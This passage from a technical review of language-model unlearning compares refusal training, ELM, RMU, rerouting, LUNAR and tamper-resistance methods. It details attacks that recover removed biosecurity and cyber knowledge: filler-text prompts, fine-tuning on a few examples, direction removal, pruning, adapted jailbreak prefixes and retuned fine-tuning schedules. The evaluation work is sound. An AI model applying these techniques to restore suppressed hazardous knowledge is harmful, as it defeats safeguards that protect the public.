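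DPO, from which NPO descends, does use the correct answer, as the rejected half of a pair whose preferred half is the refusal. Let r_w be the refusal's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and r_l the same ratio for the correct answer. Then

$$L_{DPO}(\theta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{r_l}{r_w}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

If r_w stays at 1, this is the NPO loss up to a factor of two. Otherwise only the ratio of r_l to r_w matters, and the model can shrink it by making the answer less likely or the refusal more likely. The second is often easy, since a model that knows the answer starts with a very small probability of refusing. If that probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.2, the loss with β = 1 is almost zero even if the answer is as likely as before.

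Both losses can also teach the model to refuse everything. A variant called IDK+AP therefore adds an answer-preservation term that trains the model to prefer the normal answer on the retain set. This term protects utility but has no further effect on the forgotten facts.

Little evidence shows how robust refusal training is. Fan and colleagues tallied how researchers had previously tested twelve methods and found no tests of whether DPO or IDK+AP was robust to prompts or changes to the weights. But Hong and colleagues found that DPO barely altered the value vectors, where the model presumably stores its facts.

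Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, looked for a way to distinguish refusal from ignorance in a model's activations. They took the activations for a question about a named subject and subtracted those for the same question with the identity removed. In all ten models they examined, the differences pointed in similar directions for Harry Potter but scattered for TOFU's invented authors. Across about 45 unlearning runs, attackers who supplied related context in the prompt tended to recover less knowledge when the scatter was greater (a rank correlation of about −0.5). But the direction of the relationship depended on the attack, and the study's DPO runs rewarded answers on retained topics instead of refusals, so refusal training has not yet been tested this way.

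### Imitating a novice

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), the method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced in October 2024, takes its substitute from the model itself. A language model can act as a classifier: text by a biologist is more probable after a prefix that announces an expert than after one that announces a beginner. ELM uses two such prefixes, an expert one, c₋, and a novice one, c₊, and trains the model towards

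$$P_{\text{target}}(x_t|x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t|x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t|c_+,x_{<t})}{P(x_t|c_-,x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

where x_t is the next token, x_{<t} the text so far, and η the strength of the change. Suppose that only two tokens are possible. The correct term has probability 0.7 ordinarily, 0.9 after the expert prefix and 0.2 after the novice one, and a vague word has 0.3, 0.1 and 0.8. With η = 1 the correct term gets a weight of 0.7 × 0.2/0.9, or 0.16, and the vague word 0.3 × 0.8/0.1, or 2.4. After rescaling, the correct term's probability has dropped from 70% to 6%.

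A second loss keeps the model's predictions on unrelated text unchanged, and smaller models need a third, which trains them on fluent text generated from the target distribution. Gandikota and colleagues changed only the early layers, using low-rank adapters, which are small added matrices that restrict how the weights can change. Across five models with 7 to 70 billion weights, accuracy on the biology part of WMDP fell from 64–83% to 30–34%, not far above chance. On the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 Instruct, ELM lowered this accuracy to 32.2%, compared with 46.2% for RMU, and the score on the general exam MMLU fell from 63.7% to 61.6%. ELM reduced accuracy on the Harry Potter questions to 38.3%.

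Gandikota and colleagues also looked for surviving knowledge. Linear probes scored near chance in every layer of the model they examined, and an automated search for an adversarial suffix failed after 5,000 steps. This was better evidence than the Harry Potter paper offered. But they noted that they had tested the method only on knowledge encoded in English, and that their metrics might miss harmful knowledge the model retained.

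ELM's training target is a concern because the distribution it copies comes from a model that has the knowledge and is playing someone who lacks it. A model that learned to play this role in every conversation would satisfy the loss even if it kept the knowledge.

### The June 2025 prompt study

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, used WMDP's biology questions to test eight unlearning methods on models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families: ELM, RMU, GradDiff, RMU with adversarial training on activations (RMU+LAT), tampering attack resistance (TAR), representation rerouting (RR), representation noising (RepNoise) and PullBack & proJect (PB&J). They rewrote each question as a conversation or a poem, removed jargon, translated it, or put irrelevant text in front of it.

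The original Zephyr model answered 66.5% of the questions correctly and the ELM version about 30%. With Hindi filler in front of the question, the ELM version scored 57.3%, recovering about 75% of the lost accuracy. The filler contains no biology, so it cannot have supplied the answers. Probes of the ELM model's activations also found the correct answers once the filler was added.

The next table gives the results for the Llama 3 Instruct models, all with eight billion weights. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the correct letter had the highest score of the four, so chance is 25%. The last column shows results on a 100-question version of MMLU.

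| Method | Biology, original question | Biology, Hindi filler | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5 | 54.7 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 27.3 | 27.6 | 53.3 |
| RMU+LAT | 30.0 | 27.7 | 50.1 |
| TAR | 27.1 | 31.0 | 49.6 |
| PB&J | 32.3 | 32.2 | 61.2 |
| RR | 32.4 | 32.3 | 58.5 |
| GradDiff | 27.4 | 24.8 | 45.6 |
| RepNoise | 25.3 | 24.7 | 37.2 |

The filler worked on every ELM model in the study, including Mistral, which rose from 28.9% to 47.2%. Knowledge surviving in Hindi does not explain this, because on Zephyr, translating the whole question into Hindi left ELM at 29%, while English or Latin filler raised it to about 40%. One guess is that the suppression depends on the context resembling the English text used in ELM training, and that unfamiliar text in front disrupts it. Jang and colleagues leave the cause open but suggest that how the model splits Hindi into tokens may matter.

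RMU and TAR resisted the changed prompts. However, only 37% of the Zephyr RMU model's replies were a valid answer letter, and 39% of those were correct. That is above chance and suggests that some knowledge survived, although the paper describes RMU's removal as robust. TAR, like GradDiff, RepNoise and RMU+LAT, had lost general ability, which may explain part of its resistance. The study changed only prompts, so it does not show how any of the eight methods, including ELM, would perform under tampering.

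### Does substitution add knowledge?

Sun, Manakul and colleagues argue in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) that training a model on substitute answers adds information instead of deleting it. They represent a model's knowledge as a graph in which a fact links a subject to an object, such as a historian to his birthplace. Real unlearning would delete the link, leaving the model as uncertain about the birthplace as one that had never seen the fact. Training on false birthplaces adds new links beside the old one. Some probability moves to the false answers, but there are only finitely many of them, so the model stays more certain than one that had never seen the fact. A question that rules out the false answers can then lead the model to give the true one.

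One test used WHP+, a 2024 refinement of the Harry Potter method, to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget pairs of people who have Wikipedia articles. On questions with five options, where chance is 20%, the original model scored 74% and the WHP+ model scored 37%. The WHP+ model answered yes to every yes-or-no question about the forgotten people, whether or not that was correct. It also made new errors, such as placing the German village of Rantzau in New York.

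The graph is a metaphor, and Sun and colleagues did not look for its links in the model's weights. ELM's results also show that the diagnosis is too narrow. ELM only reweights the model's own predictions, without inventing false facts, yet prompts could still recover most of the knowledge. Sun and colleagues see no sharp boundary between obfuscation and removal, since training on an unlimited number of false answers would amount to removal.

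Their alternative, DF-MCQ (distribution flattening with multiple-choice questions), avoids choosing any substitute. The model writes passages about the target person, and a language model turns them into 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions, for which nobody needs to know the right answers. Training then minimises the KL divergence between the model's probabilities P over the C answer letters and a uniform distribution U:

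$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,U) = \sum_{c} P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{1/C} = \log C - H(P)$$

Here H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is largest when all letters are equally likely. A matching term on questions about 100 celebrities keeps the other answers unchanged.

After this training, the model got 19% of the five-option questions right, with entropy at its maximum, and declined to answer 93% of open questions about the forgotten people. The first result is weak evidence of removal because the test has the same format as the training. The refusals are more interesting because the model wasn't trained on them, although Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until it refused. When the prompt forced a yes or no, the model said yes to 78% of the true statements and to between 58% and 75% of the false ones. Its answers therefore depended little on whether a statement was true, but only 23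 questions had true statements. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about neighbouring facts fell from 77% to 63%, a larger loss than WHP+ caused.

Sun and colleagues did not test DF-MCQ with relearning attacks, quantization or activation probes, and nobody appears to have published an attack on it since. The claim that it removes knowledge therefore rests on how the model answers questions, the same kind of evidence that misled readers of the Harry Potter paper.

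Other researchers have since flattened outputs in different ways. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) penalises peaks in the raw token scores directly, because the gradient of an entropy loss fades as the distribution approaches uniform. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) aims for the uncertainty that a model shows about invented facts. This target is closer to Sun and colleagues' definition than a uniform distribution is, since a model that has learned nothing about a person can still guess a nationality from the name.

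## Disrupting internal representations

RMU, which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark in 2024, works on a model's activations instead of its outputs. Representation rerouting and several newer methods do the same. Simple prompt changes rarely recover much of the knowledge these methods target, but attackers with access to the weights have restored almost all the knowledge that RMU was meant to remove.

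### How RMU works

Li and colleagues released an RMU version of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights in 32 layers. RMU measures activations at one early layer, layer 7, chosen by trial and error. Training changes only one matrix in each of layers 5, 6 and 7, the one that holds the MLP's value vectors. The 24 later layers keep their original weights.

The developer draws a random vector u once and multiplies it by a constant c, for which 6.5 is a common choice. The result, c·u, is the target for the forget set. Let h_θ(t) be the layer-7 activations for token t in the model under training, and h_0(t) those of the original model. The loss is

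$$L_{RMU}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\|h_\theta(t) - c\,u\|^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\|h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\|^2\right]$$

where L_x is the number of tokens in passage x. The first term falls to zero when every token of the forget text produces the same activations, c·u. Its gradient with respect to one token's activations is proportional to h_θ(t) − c·u, so the pull weakens as the activations approach the target, and training cannot run away as it does under gradient ascent. The second term penalises any change on the retain set, usually WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The number α sets the balance. A run is short: Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, trained for 1,000 steps in about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

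The random vector has to stay the same throughout training. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen et al., 2026) showed this with a close variant of RMU, whose target is the original activations plus a scaled random vector. With one fixed vector, Zephyr's WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new vector at every step, it fell only to 53.1%, because the random vectors average out to zero, so the average target over many steps is just the original activations.

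### Rerouting by angle

Representation rerouting, the training method behind a defence known as circuit breakers, has no target vector. It pushes the activations on unwanted text away from their original direction until the two are perpendicular. In place of a squared distance, it uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(h_\theta, h_0) = \frac{h_\theta\cdot h_0}{\|h_\theta\|\,\|h_0\|}, \qquad L_{forget} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\max\left(0,\ \cos(h_\theta, h_0)\right)\right]$$

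The cosine is 1 when the activations point in the same direction as before and 0 when they are perpendicular to it, at which point the loss no longer changes them. Making the activations longer without changing their direction does not affect the loss. A squared-distance term like RMU's still keeps the activations on the retain set close to their original values.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, put the same cosine into a preference loss. Writing d for the cosine, their forget loss is

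$$L_{KUDA} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-\beta(1-d)}\right)\right]$$

which is the NPO loss with the ratio r replaced by e^(d−1). The push on the cosine therefore has the same weight as in NPO. It starts at 1, and with β = 1 it is still 0.54 when the activations are perpendicular, so this loss keeps turning them past the point where rerouting stops.

The two kinds of target have similar effects, because a large enough random vector also leaves the activations almost perpendicular to where they were. Dang and colleagues prove that in d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction exceeds ε in absolute value with probability at most 2·exp(−(d−1)ε²/2). Zephyr's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the chance of a cosine above 0.1 is at most about three in a billion. After unlearning with the fixed random vector, the cosine with the original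 activations was 0.11.

### Why an early change can still be a switch

Changing early activations seemed more promising than changing outputs, because Hong and colleagues had found that output losses mostly alter how the last few layers read out an answer. If layer 7 outputs noise, the later layers lack the information they need to look up the fact, so neither clever questions nor probes of those layers should recover it. RMU also changes value vectors, the part of the MLP that output losses had barely altered.

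But the value vectors that RMU rewrites may not be the ones that hold the hazardous facts. The loss only rewards a particular activation pattern at layer 7 on text that resembles the forget set. The easiest way to produce that pattern is for the early layers to add a large vector when the text looks hazardous. The 24 unedited layers can then still store their facts but no longer receive their usual input. Dang and colleagues concede that their own variants of RMU may only mask knowledge in this way.

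Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that RMU behaves much like this. It is very sensitive to keywords, and once a hazardous term appears, it distorts the activations for every later token in the prompt. Changing the spelling of a question at regular intervals barely raised the model's accuracy. When they changed it only where the activations began to distort, the RMU model's accuracy came within 2.2 percentage points of the original model's on the same altered questions.

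### The 2024 attacks on RMU, NPO and DPO

Łucki and colleagues compared the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B with two models they trained, one using NPO with a retain loss and the other using DPO to prefer refusals, as a stand-in for ordinary safety training. For these two models, they had GPT-4o mini write multiple-choice questions from the WMDP texts. When scoring all three, they took each model's answer to be whichever of the four answer letters had the highest probability, so that a refusal could not hide a correct answer.

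They assumed an attacker who can read and change the weights and activations, and who either has the original model or can rebuild something like it. Li and colleagues designed RMU for models behind an interface, where an attacker has less access. The table gives percent accuracy on the 1,273 biology questions. The last row shows general ability on MMLU before any attack.

| Attack | Original | RMU | NPO | DPO |
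|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 general biology examples | – | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget examples | – | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Removing one direction per layer from the activations | – | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Optimised text before the question | – | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
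| Pruning | – | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| General ability (MMLU), no attack | 58.1 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

RMU did best against attempts to read the answer from the middle of the network, as its design suggests, but it did worst against almost everything else. Ten examples restored 92% of the accuracy RMU had removed, compared with 66% for NPO and 80% for DPO, and lowered MMLU by less than two points. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered completely.

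The ten examples that Łucki and colleagues call unrelated have nothing to do with the test questions, but they are about biology. They came from WMDP's biology retain set, which contains general biology papers selected to exclude the hazardous topics. Even so, three passes over ten examples are very unlikely to have taught the model the answers to about 400 additional questions.

Removing a direction from the activations gives cleaner evidence because it doesn't change the weights. For each layer, Łucki and colleagues averaged the difference between the unlearned and the original model's activations on forget-set questions, and removed that direction whenever the model ran. For RMU, doing this at layers 5, 6 and 7 restored all the lost accuracy, and doing it at layer 7 alone raised accuracy to 56.7%. One direction per layer can't encode the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the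 knowledge must still have been in the weights. Estimating the directions relied on the original model, which an attacker may not have. Without it, the same approach reached between 52.5% and 54.6% accuracy.

Pruning only 0.9% of the RMU model's weights restored 70% of the lost accuracy, which is also consistent with obfuscation. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, fine-tuning on five examples, removing directions and pruning each raised the RMU model's accuracy from 27.7% to almost 42%. The original model scored 42.6%, which is itself not far above chance.

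NPO held up better than RMU and DPO in most of these tests, and Łucki and colleagues interpret this as a sign of deeper unlearning. But NPO also lost six points on MMLU, while RMU lost one, so some of its resistance may come from over-forgetting.

### Why adapted jailbreaks worked

Li and colleagues reported that RMU resisted GCG, an automated jailbreak that searches for a string of characters to add after a request so that the model is more likely to begin its reply with agreement. GCG uses gradients to choose which characters to change. RMU undermines this search in two ways. The hazardous words in the request set off the distortion before the model reaches the added string. The distortion also turns the activations mostly into noise, so the gradients carry little information about which characters to try next. A failed GCG attack on RMU therefore shows little about what the model knows.

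Łucki and colleagues adapted the attack to the defence. They put the string before the question, where it could keep the distortion from starting. The search aimed to make the model's internal activations match those of the original model, with more weight on the early tokens. They optimised the string on six questions, and a single string then raised accuracy across the whole test. Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 53.9% for RMU, from 29.5% to 46.0% for NPO and from 27.9% to 49.0% for DPO. The search needed access to the activations, but the finished string is ordinary input text.

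The strings that raised multiple-choice accuracy the most did not necessarily restore the RMU model's ability to hold a conversation. With other strings, the model conversed fluently about the hazardous questions but often gave wrong answers with great confidence. The attack was much better at recovering the ability to pick the right answer from four options than the stronger ability to explain a procedure.

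The adapted search has not worked on every method in this family either. Dang and colleagues ran it in 2026 on their variant of RMU with a random vector, and biology accuracy rose only from 26.8% to 30.1%. Removing a direction from the same model's activations raised accuracy to 62.8%, so the knowledge was still there. They suspect that the noise again prevented the search from getting useful gradients.

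### Few-shot prompts and rephrased questions

In late 2024, Doshi and Cooper Stickland tested what an attacker could do with prompts alone against RMU and LLMU (implemented as gradient ascent with a KL retain term). They applied both methods to Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B Instruct, using either the WMDP texts or Wikipedia's biology articles as the forget set. They then put five solved questions from another subject before each test question, translated the question, rewrote it as a poem, or replaced its technical terms with common words.

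Their headline result, an increase in accuracy of up to 1,750%, comes from the LLMU version of Llama, whose score on the cybersecurity questions rose from 1.0% to 17.8% after translation into Farsi. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, because a reply that did not choose an option counted as wrong. Most of the increase therefore shows that the model had started answering again, and gives little evidence about whether its answers were informed. For RMU on the WMDP biology questions, the best prompts raised Zephyr's accuracy from 14.6% to 29.3% and Llama's from 10.8% to 21.3%. The original models scored 66.3% and 71.0%, respectively.

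The models' accuracy on the questions they did answer is more informative. The LLMU version of Zephyr answered about a quarter of the biology questions and got 69% of those right, slightly more than the original model's 67%. It may have answered only the questions it found easy, but it clearly still knew a good deal. The RMU version got 39% of its answers right, much less than the original but well above chance. When the forget set was biology text from Wikipedia, showing the RMU version of Llama five solved law questions raised its accuracy from 13.6% to 37.6%.

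Prompts alone thus recovered only a modest part of what RMU suppressed, consistent with Jang and colleagues' 2025 findings. Doshi and Cooper Stickland then fine-tuned the same models on OpenWebText, a broad collection of web pages not focused on biology or cybersecurity. After at most 1,000 steps, the RMU version of Zephyr scored 65.7% on the WMDP biology questions and 41.1% on cybersecurity, within a point of the original model on both. The RMU version of Llama and both LLMU models also returned to about their original scores. In most cases, 100 steps were enough.

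### Does unrelated fine-tuning restore the knowledge?

Dang and colleagues reached a different result in 2026. They fine-tuned their unlearned versions of Zephyr on between 5 and 1,000 passages from the forget set, WMDP's retain texts on neighbouring subjects, or WikiText. A small number of passages from the forget set or the retain texts fully restored the knowledge, but fine-tuning on WikiText did not.

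This conflicts with the result of Doshi and Cooper Stickland, who used web pages as unrelated to the hazardous topics as WikiText is. The length of training does not obviously explain the conflict, since Dang and colleagues went over as many as 1,000 passages three times. Łucki and colleagues' result with ten examples is consistent with this finding, because those examples came from the same WMDP retain texts that worked for Dang and colleagues.

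A likelier reason is that WikiText had already served as the retain set during unlearning. Training had kept the activations on this kind of text where they were, so the unlearned model should predict a new Wikipedia passage about as well as the original does. Fine-tuning on such passages then creates little pressure to change the early layers. Web pages are more varied, and some of them probably set off the distortion. Doshi and Cooper Stickland's measurements support this, as the RMU versions of both models predicted OpenWebText slightly worse than the originals did. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.9 to 8.5 for Zephyr and from 13.6 to 16.5 for Llama. Fine-tuning can reduce this added error most easily by weakening the switch.

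The difference could also come from the method, since Dang and colleagues attacked their own variants rather than RMU itself. Fine-tuning a single RMU model on both WikiText and OpenWebText would separate the two explanations. If the retain-set explanation is right, resistance to benign fine-tuning depends on the customer's data. Text resembling the retain set would leave the unlearning in place, while text that is more varied or closer to the forgotten field could unintentionally undo it.

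Dang and colleagues also made models unlearn biology and cybersecurity together. When they fine-tuned the random-vector version on five cybersecurity passages, its biology accuracy rose from 26.8% to 58.1%, recovering 84% of what it had lost. The cybersecurity passages could not have taught the model biology, so this result strongly suggests that a shared mechanism was suppressing both subjects.

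### Choosing where the activations go

RMU's random target often makes the model write gibberish when hazardous text appears. Newer methods use targets meant to produce more useful behaviour. Dang and colleagues replaced the random vector with directions that represent concepts, which they found by training a simple classifier on the model's activations. WMDP accuracy still fell to near chance, and the model's behaviour also shifted toward the concept. The effect extended beyond the forget set. With a refusal direction as the target, Llama 3 went from refusing 4% of harmless instructions to refusing all of them, although its MMLU score dropped by only about a point.

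The choice of target also changed which attacks worked. Fine-tuning on five biology passages from the forget set raised the random-vector model's score from 26.8% to 59.0%, but the refusal version's only from 26.2% to 44.8%. A version that used a direction for truthfulness did not recover at all after this fine-tuning. But removing a direction from the activations brought all of them to between 62% and 64%, close to the original model's 63.9%. Testing only the five-passage attack could have made the truthfulness version look successful.

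LUNAR (LLM unlearning via neural activation redirection) retrains a single MLP matrix in one layer so that questions about the forget set produce the activations that normally lead to "I don't know". The model's answers stay fluent, and its general ability suffers little. An independent red-teaming exercise tested a Llama-2-7B model that had unlearned some invented legal contracts with LUNAR. The model gave the forgotten answer about 5% of the time when sampled once per question. With 16 samples per question, the answer appeared at least once for about 30% of the questions.

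Standard tests that draw one reply per question miss this leak. If every question had the same 5% chance, 16 independent samples would produce a correct answer for about 56% of them. The lower figure means that some questions leaked often and others hardly ever. Some hits may be lucky guesses, and a reference model's score over the same 16 tries would show how many.

The red-teamer then trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding any reply that overlapped enough with the correct answer. After five passes through the training questions, the share answered correctly on the first try rose from 5% to 60%. The weights changed mostly in layers before the edited one, so training may have bypassed the edit without undoing it. This attack needs someone who can recognise a correct answer. The reward also gives the model information about the answers, so it may have learned some of them during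 training rather than recovered them.

Attacks on the activations do not have that problem. By comparing the original and unlearned weights, the red-teamer found that LUNAR's change was almost a single direction, and removing it restored every answer. Without the original model, the red-teamer estimated the direction from the unlearned model's refusals and recovered 45% of the answers, and could still clearly identify the layer that LUNAR had edited. The project was small, used synthetic contracts and tested an edit to only one layer, but its result matches Łucki and colleagues' finding for RMU that a change concentrated in one direction is easy to find and cancel.

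### Large and small directions

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a general explanation for this weakness. They applied principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, to the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Gradient ascent and the other losses they tried changed the activations mainly along the dominant directions. A relearning attack then reversed much of that change, often more than 90% of it, while changes along minor directions largely survived.

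Their theory, which treats training as approximately linear, predicts how much of the change along direction k an attacker reverses in T steps:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant, unrelated to RMU's. Suppose that an attack recovers 95% of the change along a dominant direction, which means that cσ²T is about 3. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same attack recovers about 3%, and it would need a hundred times as many steps to reach 95%. The prediction assumes that the attacker's text varies along the same dominant directions as the forget set.

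Their remedy subtracts the average activation direction and the dominant components before computing the unlearning loss, so that training has to act on the minor ones. They tested it on WMDP's cybersecurity questions by fine-tuning on most of the forget set and measuring accuracy on the rest. The original model scored 57.6%. RMU lowered this to 28.7%, and fine-tuning raised it back to 54.6%, recovering 90% of the lost accuracy. With their remedy added to RMU, fine-tuning still recovered 87%.

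The improvement came only in combination with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the training gradient at every step. RMU with both techniques had a recovered share of 45%. A different loss, which pushes the MLP outputs to be perpendicular to their original values, did better. With both techniques, the attack raised accuracy only from 25.9% to 31.6%, a recovered share of 18%, and MMLU stayed within half a point of the original. CIR accounts for much of this gain, since CIR alone cut accuracy after the attack to 37.2%. The attack used a fixed budget, and the theory implies that a longer attack would recover more.

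## Training models to resist fine-tuning

Fine-tuning restored most of what RMU, NPO and refusal training had suppressed, sometimes with only ten examples. Since 2024, researchers have tried to train models to resist this. Their methods simulate fine-tuning, or a disturbance that stands in for it, and adjust the weights until the simulated attack fails. They would mainly be used for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, and whose developers can't filter requests or withdraw the model after release. The methods looked promising in their creators' own tests in 2024, but much of the protection vanished when other researchers made small changes to the attacks.

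### Simulating the attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed tampering attack resistance (TAR). It starts with an ordinary unlearning step called random mapping, which turns the activations on hazardous text towards random vectors, as RMU does, but in every layer. The main training then minimises

$$\lambda_{TR}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A}\left[L_{TR}(a(\theta); D_{TR})\right] + \lambda_r\,L_r(\theta; D_r)$$

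where a is a fine-tuning attack drawn from a set A, a(θ) is the weights after that attack, and D_TR is hazardous text that the attack did not train on. The first term scores the model as it would be after an attack. The second keeps the unattacked model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were.

Each simulated attack lasts 64 steps. Backpropagating through all of them would take too much computation, so TAR computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights, as if the attack had added a fixed shift. It also uses the intermediate weights as the results of shorter attacks, so one run simulates many attacks.

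When Tamirisa and colleagues chose L_TR to raise the attacker's training loss, the model learned to make the loss spike in the attacker's first few steps, after which it quickly fell again. They got better results by maximising entropy, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible tokens after an attack. This kept the loss high throughout the simulated run.

They assumed an attacker who could run 1,000 to 5,000 steps, but could not use a large part of the computation needed to train a new model. For biosecurity, they ran 26 attacks of 500 steps on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with three random seeds each. The attacks varied the data, the optimizer, the batch size and the learning rate, which was typically between 0.000002 and 0.00004. The attacker changed all the weights in 24 attacks and only adapters in the other two. The table shows percent accuracy, with general knowledge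 measured on the MMLU subjects unrelated to biosecurity.

| Method | WMDP biology before attack | After attack, average of 26 | Recovered share | General knowledge before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5 | 70.5 | – | 67.3 |
| LLMU | 29.9 | 61.3 | 77% | 65.5 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 64.9 | 86% | 65.8 |
| TAR | 28.1 | 35.2 | 17% | 54.7 |

TAR had a similar advantage on the chemistry and cybersecurity questions, but its general knowledge score fell by an average of 10.6 points across the three subjects. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that some attacks using adapters or unfamiliar learning rates worked better than the others.

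### Noise, perturbed activations and flat losses

Representation noising (RepNoise), also from 2024, aims to leave nothing for fine-tuning to build on. Its loss is

$$L_r - \alpha L_f + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p(z_\theta(x)\,|\,x)\,\|\,N(0, I)\right)$$

where L_r and L_f are the ordinary training losses on harmless and harmful text, and z_θ(x) is the model's activations on harmful text. The middle term is gradient ascent, and the last pushes the activations at each layer towards random noise. *Representation Noising* (2024) presents this as a way of removing the information that the activations carry about harmful text. Its target was willingness to answer harmful questions, not the facts that WMDP tests. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of such questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, at learning rates between 0.00003 and 0.00008. They noted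 that higher rates broke the defence.

Latent adversarial training, described in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), simulates an attacker who changes the model's activations instead of its weights. At each step, a search finds the perturbation of the activations, up to a fixed size, that most encourages the unwanted behaviour. Training then teaches the model to behave well despite that perturbation. This takes much less computation than simulating 64 steps of fine-tuning, but it protects against fine-tuning only to the extent that fine-tuning shifts the activations in similar ways.

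Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) considers the weights directly. Applied to the forget loss, it minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \ell_f(\theta+\delta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

where δ is any change to the weights no longer than ρ. The unlearning has to hold at θ and everywhere within that distance. For small ρ, the worst change points along the gradient of the forget loss, so the first term is approximately

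$$\ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|$$

Training therefore lowers the forget loss ℓ_f and flattens it around the trained weights, so an attacker has to move the weights further before the text becomes probable again. However, an attacker can move them further than ρ, and minimises the ordinary training loss rather than ℓ_f. If ℓ_f is NPO, it is already nearly flat once the text is improbable, even where the attacker's loss is still steep.

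*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) reports that this kind of smoothing significantly improved robustness to relearning, and that SAM was particularly effective, including against jailbreaks.

Invariance-based unlearning (ILU) aims to make unlearning survive when customers fine-tune a model for their own purposes. It borrows from invariant risk minimization, which looks for one solution that works well across several datasets. During unlearning, ILU penalizes solutions that training on an unrelated dataset would change, so later fine-tuning should be less likely to undo the unlearning. Dang and colleagues may have seen the same effect by accident when fine-tuning on WikiText, their retain set, did not bring the knowledge back. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that using one unrelated dataset also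 protected against fine-tuning on new tasks. On WMDP, ILU was on average 23% more robust than RMU over six fine-tuning tasks, and the model learned those tasks as well as before.

SAM and ILU's developers measured these gains themselves. The same group, Fan and colleagues, also compared twelve methods. Methods that lower output probabilities mostly resisted relearning on forget data better, while methods that disrupt activations better resisted unrelated fine-tuning. A method's resistance to one kind of fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence of its resistance to the other. Methods that resisted relearning better also tended to resist jailbreaks better.

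### The durability study

Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024). They tested the models that the developers had released, and considered only the kind of attacker that the developers claimed each defence could resist. They first reran the developers' code with the same settings, except that they shuffled the fine-tuning data differently on each of five runs.

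Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three TAR attacks failed completely and that the other raised biology accuracy to about 45%. Those figures fell within the range of the five runs. But for each of the three attacks, the most accurate run exceeded 60%, compared with 28% before the attack and 71% for the original Llama model, so it recovered at least 74% of the lost accuracy. The results for RepNoise were similar. At the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as a model with no defence.

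The best of five runs is a fair measure here because an attacker who has the released weights can repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds. If a single run succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of five independent runs succeeds about 83% of the time.

The original TAR tests showed so little variation because of a software bug. The data loader replaced the researchers' random seeds with a default one, so the test attacks presented their text in orders that the simulated attackers had also used. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed and fixed the bug. In their updated paper, TAR holds up consistently for 500 steps, but at 1,000 steps the result depends on the order of the data, although the abstract still claims resistance to thousands of steps.

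In RepNoise's tests, Qi and colleagues found that 75% of the questions used to measure harmfulness also appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. They kept this overlap in their main comparison so that only the attack would differ. When they replaced the developers' training code with a widely used library, the attacks on RepNoise became more consistent and made the model as harmful as the undefended one.

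### Why a defence fits one recipe

Changing only the learning rate schedule turned the attack on TAR that failed most often into the one that worked most reliably. Qi and colleagues reran one of the original attacks on all the weights, at the same learning rate and for the same 1,000 steps, but made the learning rate rise more gradually at the start and decline towards the end. The modified attack recovered most of the biology accuracy on every seed, while the original sometimes failed.

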